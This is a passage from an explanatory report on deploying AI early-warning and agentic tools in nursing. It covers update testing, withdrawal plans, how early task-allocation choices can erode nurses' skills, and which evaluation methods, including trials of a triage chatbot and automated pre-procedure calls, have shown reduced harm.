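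Testing every update with nurses would be too expensive for a tool that changes every week. A developer could replay past cases for every update and test with nurses only when the pattern of errors, the threshold or the display has changed. The rule's weakness is that somebody must decide how large a change has to be to require that test, and the National Academies acknowledge that "meaningful" changes still need a definition. A developer with a release date to meet shouldn't make that decision alone.

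The hospital also needs a plan for withdrawing the tool. If it has cut its night rounds because of the tool, switching the tool off at midnight leaves patients without either form of monitoring. The National Academies recommend mapping which other processes depend on an AI system, so that people know what a failure would disrupt. The hospital could check the map by turning the tool off for an hour in a planned exercise, with extra staff present.

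### How an early choice causes later failures

Monitoring may reveal a problem long after the decision that caused it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, August 2026) is a review that tries to trace such connections. It groups the risks into six clusters: badly calibrated trust, mental burden, gaps in accountability, loss of ability, conflicting goals, and anxiety or stress about AI. It also describes how one can lead to another across four stages: task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption.

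These stages describe how people and AI work together, not the life of a system. A nurse and a warning tool can go through the first three in a single shift. "Adoption" means that an organisation gradually absorbs AI into its work, so it happens mostly during daily use rather than when the hospital introduces the tool.

Suppose that, when allocating tasks, the hospital tries to save nurses' time by asking them only to click "seen" on each alert and letting a doctor decide whether to visit the patient. During interaction, nurses see mostly false alerts and have no decision to make, so they stop looking at the readings behind the score. At the feedback stage, they never learn which alerts were right because the doctor's findings go into a different part of the record. After two years of adoption, newer nurses have had little practice at judging which patients are getting worse, so when the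 tool misses one, they do too.

If an incident review finds that a nurse overlooked a sick patient and recommends only more training, the nurse's role stays the same and the next nurse will have the same difficulty. It may be better to let nurses decide which alerts need a doctor and to tell them what the doctor found.

Ahmed and colleagues also warn that fixing one risk can worsen another. For example, long explanations can tire people so much that they accept answers without reading them, and cognitive forcing can increase workload and frustration. A hospital that changes the alert screen should therefore measure workload as well as errors.

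The chain of events is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues say that the strength and direction of the links remain largely untested. Nurses who click "seen" all night might keep their skills through their own rounds. A hospital might also have given nurses a passive role because it already had too few experienced ones. Researchers could test the links by having nurses click "seen" on some wards and make the decisions on others, with the same tool on both, and following the wards for a year or two.

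### Which methods have reduced harm

The best evidence of reduced harm comes from trials that compare patient outcomes with and without a tool, like those of CONCERN and the Swedish breast screening programme. Although a trial doesn't reduce harm by itself, it shows whether a particular tool does, so a hospital can decide whether to keep using it.

So far, the other methods have only been shown to find problems, and some haven't been shown to do even that on a new system. The AI Mismatch grids fit six systems whose results were already known. The method for early failure analysis has been illustrated with an imaginary example. Joint Activity Testing has the strongest record of the three because it found dangerous weaknesses in real technologies that had looked impressive in isolation. But nobody has compared harm at hospitals that used any of these methods with harm at similar hospitals that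 didn't.

The early methods are still useful. A hospital that calculates that 98 of its 114 alerts will be false can reconsider its plans without waiting for a randomised trial. The case for these methods rests on such calculations and on their low cost. It is weaker for problems that depend on nurses' reactions, which planners can only guess at until they test the system with people. A hospital with little money could reasonably do the base-rate calculation, observe the ward for a few days, and spend most of its remaining budget on testing how nurses respond to wrong predictions and monitoring what happens after launch.

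Few AI systems in nursing have reached the stage where researchers could measure harm. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports. In 13, the system met all three of the review's criteria for acting like an agent: it took several steps towards a goal, changed course in response to new information, and used outside tools or handed over to staff when needed. Only two of those 13 reports evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients.

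One was a randomised trial at an outpatient reception, with 2,164 patients in the analysis. Half dealt mainly with a chatbot, which called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty, and half dealt with nurses alone. Patients in the chatbot group gave a higher average satisfaction rating (3.91 against 3.39) and had to repeat their questions less often. But the mechanism for calling a nurse missed six of 40 responses that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. The trial didn't measure patients' later health or the nurses' total workload.

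The other study covered 1,606 automated phone calls that prepared patients for medical procedures. A registered nurse reviewed every call. The researchers estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes preparing each patient, while nurses estimated that it usually took 20 minutes. The study had no concurrent comparison group, and its estimate left out gaps of 40 minutes or more between signed reports, some of which may have included work on difficult cases.

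Both studies show that nurses and AI can share a task without obvious major failures, which is useful to know before a larger trial, but neither shows that patients were safer. El Arab and colleagues also found no study that evaluated what happens after an AI makes a mistake, including who is responsible for it and how the patient can get it put right.
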